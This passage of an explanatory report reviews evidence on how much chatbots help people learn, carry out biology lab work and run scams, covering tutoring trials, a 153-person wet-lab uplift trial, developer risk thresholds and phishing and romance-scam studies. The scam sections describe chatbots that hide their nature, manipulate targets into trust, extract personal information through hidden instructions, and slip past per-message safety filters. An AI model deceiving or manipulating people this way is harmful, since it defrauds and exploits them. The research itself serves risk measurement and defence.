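More recently, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students material for an exam with a reward for good performance. Some had only a textbook, while others also had an AI tutor, either from the start or only after reading by themselves. The tutor improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading. However, its users had the textbook plus whatever the tutor told them, so the content was not matched.

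### Chatbot tutors in schools

Trials in schools compare AI tutors with teaching rather than with reading. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organization Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the 48 mathematics classes used Gemini's tutoring mode in two of their four weekly lessons. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterward. The other classes continued as usual.

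The classes with Gemini gained an extra 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. But these classes also had new equipment and specially prepared lessons, and their students worked in pairs, so the trial can't show how much the conversation with Gemini contributed.

In the Google study, students who were already good at mathematics gained the most, whereas in VanLehn's fifth experiment only the weaker students benefited from a tutor. The Google team suspects that lower motivation, reading skills and familiarity with computers held the others back. A human tutor can notice that a student is lost and step in, but a chatbot depends on what the student manages to type. If this difference explains the results, a chatbot may help a complete beginner less than someone who knows enough to describe the problem.

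Oreopoulos and Low ran a longer trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. For two school years, randomly chosen grades used the online practice platform Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software.

The program raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and by an estimated 0.14 for students who took part throughout the second year. Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor produces similar gains. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question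 or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but usage did not detectably change.

The trial is weak evidence about what Khanmigo does for people who use it, because students who ignore a tutor can't learn much from it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but that most students don't use it as a tutor. A person who opens a chatbot to learn something dangerous probably has a question and a reason to persist, so the average result in a remedial class could understate what that person would gain.

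### Feeling that one has learned

People may be poor judges of what a chatbot has taught them. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an essay, a chatbot conversation and a text-based adventure game that each presented five facts about recycling or public transit. The software tracked which facts had come up and steered the chats and games toward the rest. Immediately afterward, participants rated how much they had learned, and a day later they took a quiz.

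| Format | Participants | Felt learning (out of 5) | Quiz score a day later (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 14 | 4.07 | 2.07 |
| Chatbot | 14 | 4.29 | 2.93 |
| Game | 15 | 3.30 | 2.60 |

Players of the game reported learning less than the essay's readers did, but they scored higher on the quiz. The chatbot's users ranked highest on both measures. The differences in quiz scores were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 43 participants. The chats averaged almost ten minutes and the games 13, so extra time with the facts may have helped. The study had no group that took the quiz without seeing the facts, so we cannot calculate a multiplier from the scores.

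Neither the number of turns nor the length of the session was meaningfully related to quiz scores, though with so few people, a real relationship could have gone unnoticed. Still, a safety researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot taught someone a dangerous skill should test the skill, because a long and lively conversation, or a user who says it helped, is poor evidence of learning.

### Performing with help and learning

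A learner's work while the chatbot is available can be just as misleading, because it shows what she can do with help rather than what she can still do without it. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), as Oreopoulos and Low describe it, high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than other students but did worse on a later exam without it. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that their scores were 17% lower than those of students who had never used the tool. A version of the chatbot that offered only tutoring-style guidance did not lower exam scores.

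An unrestricted chatbot lets the learner skip the attempt in the tutoring loop. She asks for the next step, copies it, and never finds out whether she could have produced it herself. Oreopoulos and colleagues found a weaker version of the same gap when they tested an AI tutor in a single class. The tutor made students more accurate on the next question, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

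Teachers care about learning because students may not have the tool in exams or at work, but people who misuse a chatbot can often keep using it. Someone who wants working malicious software does not need to understand it if the chatbot can write and repair it. For tasks done entirely at a keyboard, how well people perform with the chatbot is therefore usually a better measure of risk than what they learn from it. Testing people after taking the chatbot away could underestimate the danger.

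Depending on an AI still limits a misuser. Someone who has copied every step will have trouble noticing when one is wrong, and he may not know how to continue if a safeguard blocks the next reply. For physical tasks, he must also carry out the instructions and describe accurately what went wrong, so laboratory trials with novices are more informative about weapons than quizzes.

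## What a chatbot adds to documents and search in weapons work

Much of the science needed for a biological weapon is already public. If would-be attackers lacked only information, a chatbot would add little to what a search engine provides. Those who think conversation matters argue that practical work goes wrong in ways documents don't cover, and that a chatbot can help someone find out why.

### When the instructions run out

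Home brewing is a harmless example of what a chatbot adds to documents. A brewer follows a recipe, and her beer stops fermenting after two days. Her book lists five possible causes but not which one applies to her. A chatbot can ask how warm the room is and how old the yeast was, look at a photograph, and suggest a quick test. If the test rules out one cause, she reports the result and gets another suggestion, as in the tutoring loop. But the chatbot depends on what she reports, and she may never mention that she cleaned the bucket with bleach if she doesn't realize it could matter.

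The knowledge that an experienced brewer has and the book leaves out is often called tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) defines it as skills and insights that people have but find hard to document or teach, because they come from experience, context or muscle memory. Some of it is judgment that an expert could write down but usually hasn't. Some is physical skill, and some is spread across a team whose members each know a part. A chatbot can plausibly help with the judgment, but it can only describe a hand movement, which a video shows better.

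Jia and her co-authors, who work at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a protection. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. Most of those graduates had teachers and a working laboratory, though, so the figure is weak evidence of how someone would do alone.

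They also argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. If so, the danger is greater than people assume, but a chatbot may add less to it, because a novice could acquire those skills by practicing. The chatbot matters most when someone needs an expert's judgment and has no expert to ask.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude from a set of examples that models can already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. Examples of guidance can't show whether a user would manage to follow it, so researchers need to test that by watching people try.

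### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people about as skilled as the misuser they have in mind, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets AI models as well as the internet, and the other gets only the internet. Both attempt the same tasks, and ideally the scorers don't know who was in which group.

Researchers have to block AI answers in search engines for the control group. They may also let participants read discussion forums but not post, so that nobody gets help from a human expert. A group that can read almost anything but can't ask anyone questions is a good static baseline, though it is slightly worse off than a real misuser, who could ask strangers online. As with other uplift ratios, the comparison can't isolate the effect of conversation.

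The choice of outcome to measure matters even more. In the cheapest studies, participants write a plan and experts grade it. Nobody carries out the plan, so these studies don't test whether a chatbot helps with troubleshooting, which is what makes chatbots worrying. A model can also make a plan read better without making it more likely to work. Laboratory studies can measure whether the work succeeds, for example by checking whether cells grow or die.

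Laboratory studies are still only a proxy, because ethical researchers would not ask volunteers to make a weapon and instead give them harmless work that calls for similar skills. The studies are also slow and expensive, and before 2026 the public ones had ten participants or fewer, were short, or both.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About half were studying biological subjects, so the participants were new to the lab work but not always to biology.

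All participants took a four-hour course in using chatbots. Then 77 people got access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 got only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which filter dangerous requests, were turned off. Four people in the internet group later admitted they had occasionally used AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

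Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with chatbots completed all three, compared with five without. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded. Some shares are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

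| Task | Internet only | With chatbots | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

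None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are very wide. The interval for the main outcome is compatible with chatbots cutting success to a quarter of its level without them or raising it more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. Using the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

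The secondary results lean toward a benefit. People with chatbots succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the chatbot group succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. I would not make much of that result alone, because the researchers tested several tasks and two versions of the sample, so one significant result could easily occur by chance.

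Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that chatbots would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is above 1. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of these steps, more people succeeded in the chatbot group than in the comparison group. Because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, but it fits with the chatbots having helped people get started.

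A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for the average novice with those models. A few people may still have gained a lot. The researchers looked for such a group by comparing people by reasoning score and by experience with biology and chatbots. They found none, but they could make these comparisons only for the cell-growing task.

Participants in the trial sent an average of 23 messages a day and spent more time with chatbots than on any single website, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos aren't interactive, but watching someone handle cells without contaminating them may teach the skill better than asking questions. The tutoring experiments showed that participants' ratings are an unreliable guide to what taught them most, though here the ratings are consistent with the modest results. Participants who used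 the chatbots more did not do better at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that conversation was useless, because people who are stuck probably ask more questions.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many readers took the trial as proof that hand skills are the real barrier, and the DNA task seemed to show this clearly. Of the 60 people in the chatbot group who requested materials for the task, Hong and colleagues counted 56 who requested the right ones, but only 12 made the right product.

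In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 did, or 41%, whereas the original count implied 21%.

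Choosing the right pieces takes no manual skill and can be done at a computer, and the chatbots often gave wrong advice about it. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so we can't assume that 41% of the others would have succeeded with better advice. But the reanalysis undermines the idea that the chatbots gave good advice and people failed because they lacked manual skill.

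It also counts against the simplest version of the troubleshooting argument. Participants could have their DNA checked and get the results within a day, so they had feedback and an assistant to discuss it with. At least 27 people still had the wrong materials when they gave up or ran out of time. Conversation corrects mistakes only if the assistant can recognize them, and a chatbot that gave bad advice may well defend it later.

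Better models would change little if hand skills were the main obstacle, but they should help more if bad advice was a large part of it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This makes greater uplift plausible, but only another trial with people could measure it.

### Plans and computer tasks

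The earlier studies asked for written answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarizes two well-known ones from 2024. OpenAI gave 100 participants questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 were at most slightly more accurate than those with the internet alone, and the difference was not significant. In RAND's exercise, teams planned an attack with or without a language model, and their plans did not differ significantly in viability.

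Language models are best at writing, so a small effect on written plans suggests that the models of the time offered little beyond a search engine. However, those models are now very old, and neither study could test help with practical failures.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between having chatbots and only the internet. Another 47, who could program, typically did one long task each. Chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%.

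The figure of 4.16 in the first section comes from this study. The researchers describe it as how many times more accurate the novices became, but it appears to be an odds ratio, because dividing 17% by 5% gives about 3.4. By either measure, the gain is much larger than any in the laboratory trial. A novice at a computer can use the model's answer as it stands, without the physical work a laboratory requires.

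Some of the gain seems to have come from the back-and-forth with the chatbot. On most tests, the chatbot group's scores kept improving as people worked, while the control group's barely changed. According to an automated analysis of the written answers, chatbot access also raised the share of people who corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, though the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67. Yet only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, and far more chose explanations or finding information.

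Chatbots gave no measurable advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem for which the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper. People with chatbots scored 0.53 out of 1 and people without scored 0.58, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, the chatbot's advantage elsewhere came largely from finding the right information, and it disappeared once the static material was good enough, as it did when VanLehn's team rewrote their physics lessons for beginners. The comparison is flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. Still, it is the closest this research comes to comparing conversation with static text of the same content.

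### A capable model in a novice's hands

Before the laboratory trial, tests of the models alone had looked alarming. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in Hong's trial had access to o3 for all eight weeks, but it did not give them a virologist's expertise.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices who could consult models scored lower than models working alone. On a molecular biology test, the scores were 0.25 and 0.49 respectively, and on a broader set of laboratory questions they were 0.42 and 0.61. The novices could have pasted each question into the best model and copied the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that poor judgment about when to rely on the models may partly explain the gap.

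Models working alone did not always outscore novices who used chatbots. On a test of human pathogens, the novices matched the average model, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, they scored 0.28 while the best model alone scored 0.21. Zhang and colleagues interpret the second result as suggesting that conversation helps with less structured problems. But a few participants had found full questions from that exam online, which makes it a poor test of the idea.

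The same thing happens outside biology. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Given the full descriptions and no human user, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used their usual sources at home.

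A conversation can lose information at several points. The user may leave out a symptom, or a step in the experiment, because she doesn't know it matters. Test questions rarely have this problem, since an expert has already included the relevant facts. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph, although a photograph of a failed experiment can show details the user wouldn't think to describe.

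A novice may also ask the wrong question, such as how to repeat a step when she should have chosen a different method. A good human adviser would notice and ask what she was trying to achieve. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of models' ability to plan laboratory work, gives each model a single fixed request. Its developers acknowledge that this leaves no room for clarifying questions or for revising a plan after feedback. A model's skill at drawing out missing facts could therefore help a novice a great deal without affecting the model's test score.

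Finally, a novice may get the right answer and not use it. Most of Zhang's participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In the laboratory, by contrast, people followed advice that was wrong. Both problems arise because novices can't tell good advice from bad. Trusting the model more becomes the better policy as models become more reliable.

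Trials may understate what a determined person could do. In an article for the AI testing organization METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial notes that a trial's results depend on both the model and the participants' skill in using it. Many people are slow to learn how to use a new model, and it can take months for others to build tools that make it more useful. In other ways the trial was easier than real misuse, because participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials.

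### From mid-2025 to late 2026

AI developers now act as if there is a real risk of chatbots helping novices make weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2.

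Anthropic called the judgment about CB-2 much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. The company reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable, is the same model with strong biology safeguards, and that only approved organizations get Mythos.

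OpenAI's High threshold covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI first applied it to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while Hong's participants were still in the laboratory. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Precaution is a reasonable basis for safeguards, but it means that a High classification isn't itself evidence of uplift.

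In a newer uplift trial, Anthropic had people write virology protocols to test Claude Mythos Preview, though this was again only a written exercise. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on that model's system card, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 out of 1 for the control group to 0.68 for people using the new model as an agent. Their protocols still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Someone following one of those protocols would presumably have run into several serious problems, and a written test can't show whether the model would have helped solve them.

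Standard benchmarks are also becoming less useful for tracking the change. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

Hong's null result covers mid-2025 models and does not settle what late-2026 models can do for a novice. Its most useful contribution may be a rough baseline for how often novices succeed with only the internet, which experts had disagreed about. The experts and a group of skilled forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without chatbots and 27% with them, so they overestimated both the novices and the chatbots.

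The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial instead found that chatbots multiplied success by five. The smaller increase in outbreak risk makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid getting caught, and a chatbot may help less with those.

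Repeating the trial would be feasible, since the original cost $1.9 million, less than some biology benchmarks. METR's author proposes running such trials about twice a year. Speed is the harder problem, because four people took more than a year to set up and run this one, and AI companies released four new frontier models while the participants were working.

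## How scam chatbots build trust over repeated messages

The novices in the laboratory trial knew they were using a chatbot and wanted its help. In a scam, the chatbot talks to the target, who may not know that a chatbot is writing the replies. The person misusing the chatbot is the scammer, who wants the target's money and has to decide how long a conversation is worth having to get it.

Some scams, such as email phishing, involve almost no conversation. The scammer poses as a bank, an employer or a colleague and asks the reader to click a link, which may lead to a fake login page or harmful software. Romance and investment frauds can take weeks or months, and the scammer adjusts each message to what the target has said. Criminals often combine these two frauds in a scheme called romance-baiting, in which a supposed friend or lover recommends a fake investment.

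### From a wrong number to an empty account

Suppose a widower gets a friendly text that seems meant for somebody else. He points out the mistake, and the stranger apologizes and keeps chatting. Within a few days she knows his job, his family, his daily routine and whether he has ever invested. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers and many of them victims of trafficking. The interviews showed that operators use these first exchanges to drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep voicing doubts.

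The widower looks promising, so the scammer moves the chat to a private messaging app and writes every day. She asks how his hospital appointment went, shares invented troubles of her own, and mentions now and then that her investments are doing well. After some weeks, when he trusts her, she asks him to try a modest sum on the trading platform she says she uses. The platform is fake, but it shows a profit and lets him withdraw some of it, which seems to prove her honest. She then asks him to invest more. When he tries to take out his savings, the platform displays made-up fees and errors until he runs out of money or gives up.

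A leaflet could advertise the same platform, but it could not remember the appointment or answer his worries about withdrawals.

A language model could plausibly do most of the typing in these scams. It can vary the opening messages, recall what each target said, keep a false life story consistent and reply in the target's language at any hour. In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, mostly by text. This is only one division's figure, and it measures how much of the work is chatting, not how much AI already does.

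The other 13% managed the operation, laundered the money and took over once a target was ready to invest. Insiders said syndicates leave this last stage to their most skilled people because one error could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep that job even if models take over the earlier stages.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build the trust by itself. They recruited volunteers around a university for a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, believing that both were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that imitated human texting habits and kept summaries of earlier days. Both partners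 followed a week-long plan based on real scam playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic.

On the last day of the study, the AI and the human partner each asked the volunteers to install a harmless phone app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, about ten (46%) installed it for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. They also gave the AI a higher overall trust score (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be rare if they had trusted both partners equally) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

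The difference in compliance is about six people. By a standard exact test for paired answers, this difference would be statistically significant only if everyone who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The human also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool.

The researchers acknowledge that the human partners were a fairly weak benchmark because they lacked a real scammer's months of practice. The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, whereas most real targets can ignore the first message. Installing an app for a study partner is far less risky than handing over savings.

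The evidence that a model can pass as a friend for a week is stronger. Some volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them accepted the AI's excuses and concluded that it was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but some volunteers may have been more suspicious during the week than they admitted.

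This experiment can't produce a multiplier, because both partners held conversations and nobody received the request in a single message.

The same team found that safeguards that check messages one at a time miss this kind of fraud. They had a model write 250 week-long dialogues covering the contact and trust-building stages, and ran three commercial filters on every message. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting dialogues, and those few flags were for innocent remarks. A kind question about someone's day contains nothing harmful for a filter to detect. Real scam chats may contain clearer warning signs than these synthetic ones, although specialists checked a sample for realism.

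Simulations can produce far more conversations than a trial with people. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyzes 18,648 dialogues in which one model played the scammer and another the victim. These dialogues are useful for studying tactics and defenses, but they can't show how many people would pay, because a simulated victim has no savings to lose and doesn't miss anyone.

### Getting people to talk about themselves

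A scammer needs facts about the target early on to decide whether to continue and to make later messages personal. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well chatbots can extract such facts. The study randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined four styles with three openly available models. One style was an ordinary assistant, and the other three had hidden instructions to collect personal information. Of those three, the first asked for it outright, the second helped with the user's request before asking, and the third also offered sympathy and stories about other people's experiences.

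All three malicious styles got users to share far more personal information than the ordinary assistant, which rarely asked for any. The two blunter styles collected the most, but they made people uneasy, and some users gave false names or vague answers. The sympathetic chatbots collected less, though a larger share of it was probably true. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, of whom 33 had talked to one of the blunter chatbots and four to a sympathetic one. Users trusted the sympathetic chatbots about as much as the ordinary assistant.

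For a rough static baseline, the researchers showed another 50 people an optional form that offered a more personal chat in exchange for details such as age, city and income. Twelve of them (24%) filled in at least part of it. In the two chatbot groups chosen for comparison, 97.5% and 93% of people disclosed something, about four times the share who filled in the form.

A multiplier of 4 is probably too high. Zhan and colleagues recruited the form group separately and compared it with two of their most successful chatbots. The form also had a button for continuing without answering, which made refusing easier than when a chatbot asks directly. But part of the gap seems to come from interactivity, since a chatbot can ask again, follow up on an answer and pick a moment when the question seems natural. The ordinary assistant's results show that people reveal little in a chat unless the chatbot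 is trying to find things out.

### One email and one click

The best evidence on one-shot scams comes from phishing trials. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people, recruited mainly at universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a trial with about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). In both trials, software searched the web for facts about each recipient, and a language model used those facts to write a personal email. The table shows how many people clicked the link.

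| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, from existing scams | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, by AI with human edits | 56% | Not tested |
| Targeted, by people | 54% | 24.2% |

In the larger trial, AI helped by making personalized emails cheap to produce. Generic emails did about equally badly whether a person or a model wrote them. Personalized emails written by AI did much better and cost about three cents each. Those written by people did better still, but 100 of them took almost 12 hours to produce. More information about the recipient did not help the AI. Recipients with the most material about them online were the least likely to click, possibly because the model wrote vaguer emails when it had a detailed profile.

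Click rates depend heavily on the setting. The rate for AI-written personal emails was five times as high in Heiding's trial, where participants were expecting tailored offers, as in Czybik's, where they had recently received a warning about phishing. In a Reuters test described by Carrier Management (2025), about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written scam emails. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, told working adults that the emails were simulated and asked what they would do. The odds of intending to click rose by 28% with each added level of personal detail, but survey answers may not match what people do when they are going through a busy inbox.

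Dividing the 46% who installed the AI partner's app by one of these click rates does not give a meaningful multiplier, because clicking a link and installing an app are different acts. Using Heiding's 54% gives 0.85, which would make a week of conversation less effective than one email, while using Czybik's 10% gives 4.6. The click rates also include people who never opened the email, whereas the compliance rate covers only volunteers who completed a week of daily chats. Nobody in any of these trials lost money. To get a multiplier, researchers would have to make the same request to two randomly chosen groups, in a single message to one and after a week of conversation to the other.

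### What a conversation costs

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that romance scams are an old form of fraud, and that nineteenth-century swindlers worked by letter and telegram. Before chatbots, victims of modern romance scams were already talking to a person who remembered what they said and answered their doubts. Replacing that person with a chatbot mainly changes the cost of the conversation, because the chatbot is no more interactive than the person was.

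A simple formula shows why the cost matters:

expected profit per target = pL − ch

Here p is the chance that the target pays, L is the amount lost, c is the hourly cost of the conversation and h is its length in hours.

As an invented example, suppose 0.5% of targets lose $5,000 each, so the average target brings in $25. If a person paid $3 an hour spends twenty hours messaging each target, the labor costs $60 and the scammer loses $35 per target. If an AI can hold the whole conversation for $1, the scammer makes $24 per target, even though the scam is no more convincing.

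Scammers who rely on human labor can profit by choosing their targets carefully. At $60 per target, they break even if 1.2% of targets pay, which helps explain why they drop doubtful people early. If chatbots cut the cost to $1 per target, scammers would break even if 0.02% paid. It could then be worthwhile to spend weeks on people whom human scammers now ignore, and the number of victims could rise even if people were no easier to fool.

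The AI could earn more per target even if it were worse at the job. If careful selection of targets raised the human operators' success rate to 2%, they would earn $40 per target. An AI that succeeded half as often with the same targets would earn $49.

Human labor may be more competitive with AI than this example suggests. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Workers also handle many chats at once. At ten chats per worker, the labor cost in the example falls from $60 to $6 per target, and the scam becomes profitable without AI. But the formula leaves out the cost of housing and guarding workers and the risk of police raids. Falling model prices may also have changed the comparison since the interviews ended in 2025.

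Heiding and colleagues made a similar calculation for phishing. They assumed that a successful attack earns $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a rate borrowed from legitimate marketing. At Russian wages, a human expert would lose about $2 an hour, while the automated system would earn about $95. The expert's and the system's emails had almost identical click rates, so nearly all of the difference comes from the time saved. The attacker would have to email about 10,200 people to recover the cost of building the system.

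### What scammers use AI for

Official figures suggest that frauds built on conversation take much more money than phishing. Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime center passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Investment fraud caused the largest reported losses, at $8.6 billion, and confidence and romance fraud accounted for $929 million. Phishing was among the most frequent complaints but was not in the top ten by losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. These categories understate the damage from phishing, because the FBI may record a crime that begins with a phishing email under another name, such as business email compromise. Some investment frauds also involve little conversation.

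For 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Of that, $632 million was lost to investment fraud, about 7% of all investment-fraud losses. Victims can report only the AI they notice, so the real share is probably higher, though some may wrongly blame AI. The count also covers fake profiles and other synthetic content, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so it is not a measure of chatbot scams alone.

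Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Its routine uses were translating, polishing the style of messages, and drafting replies to victims, which a worker then copied and pasted into the chat. A minority described small tests in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported using a model to run the whole trust-building stage.

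OpenAI's investigations mostly found the same uses. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that may have contacted hundreds of targets. The network used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, invent identities and keep office records, including workers' debts. In another operation, which OpenAI named False Witness, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost in earlier frauds and used ChatGPT mostly for translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concludes that offenders were adding AI to their existing routines rather than designing new ones around it.

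In an operation that OpenAI called Date Bait, advertisements for a fake dating service led young men in Indonesia to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. It asked what kind of relationship they wanted and sent them to Telegram, where the scam continued through both automated messages and human operators. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them for larger and larger payments. The scammers' records suggest that they targeted hundreds of people at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI also thinks that the targeted advertisements did much to bring in victims, and better conversation from the chatbot would not replace those advertisements.

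Other criminals sell the tools, such as a romance-scam bot that Anthropic documented in August 2025. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* describes it as a Telegram bot, offered for sale online, that manipulated victims in several languages. Developers report only the misuse they detect on their own services, so their reports would miss a scammer who runs an open model on his own computer. Full automation may therefore be more common than these cases suggest.

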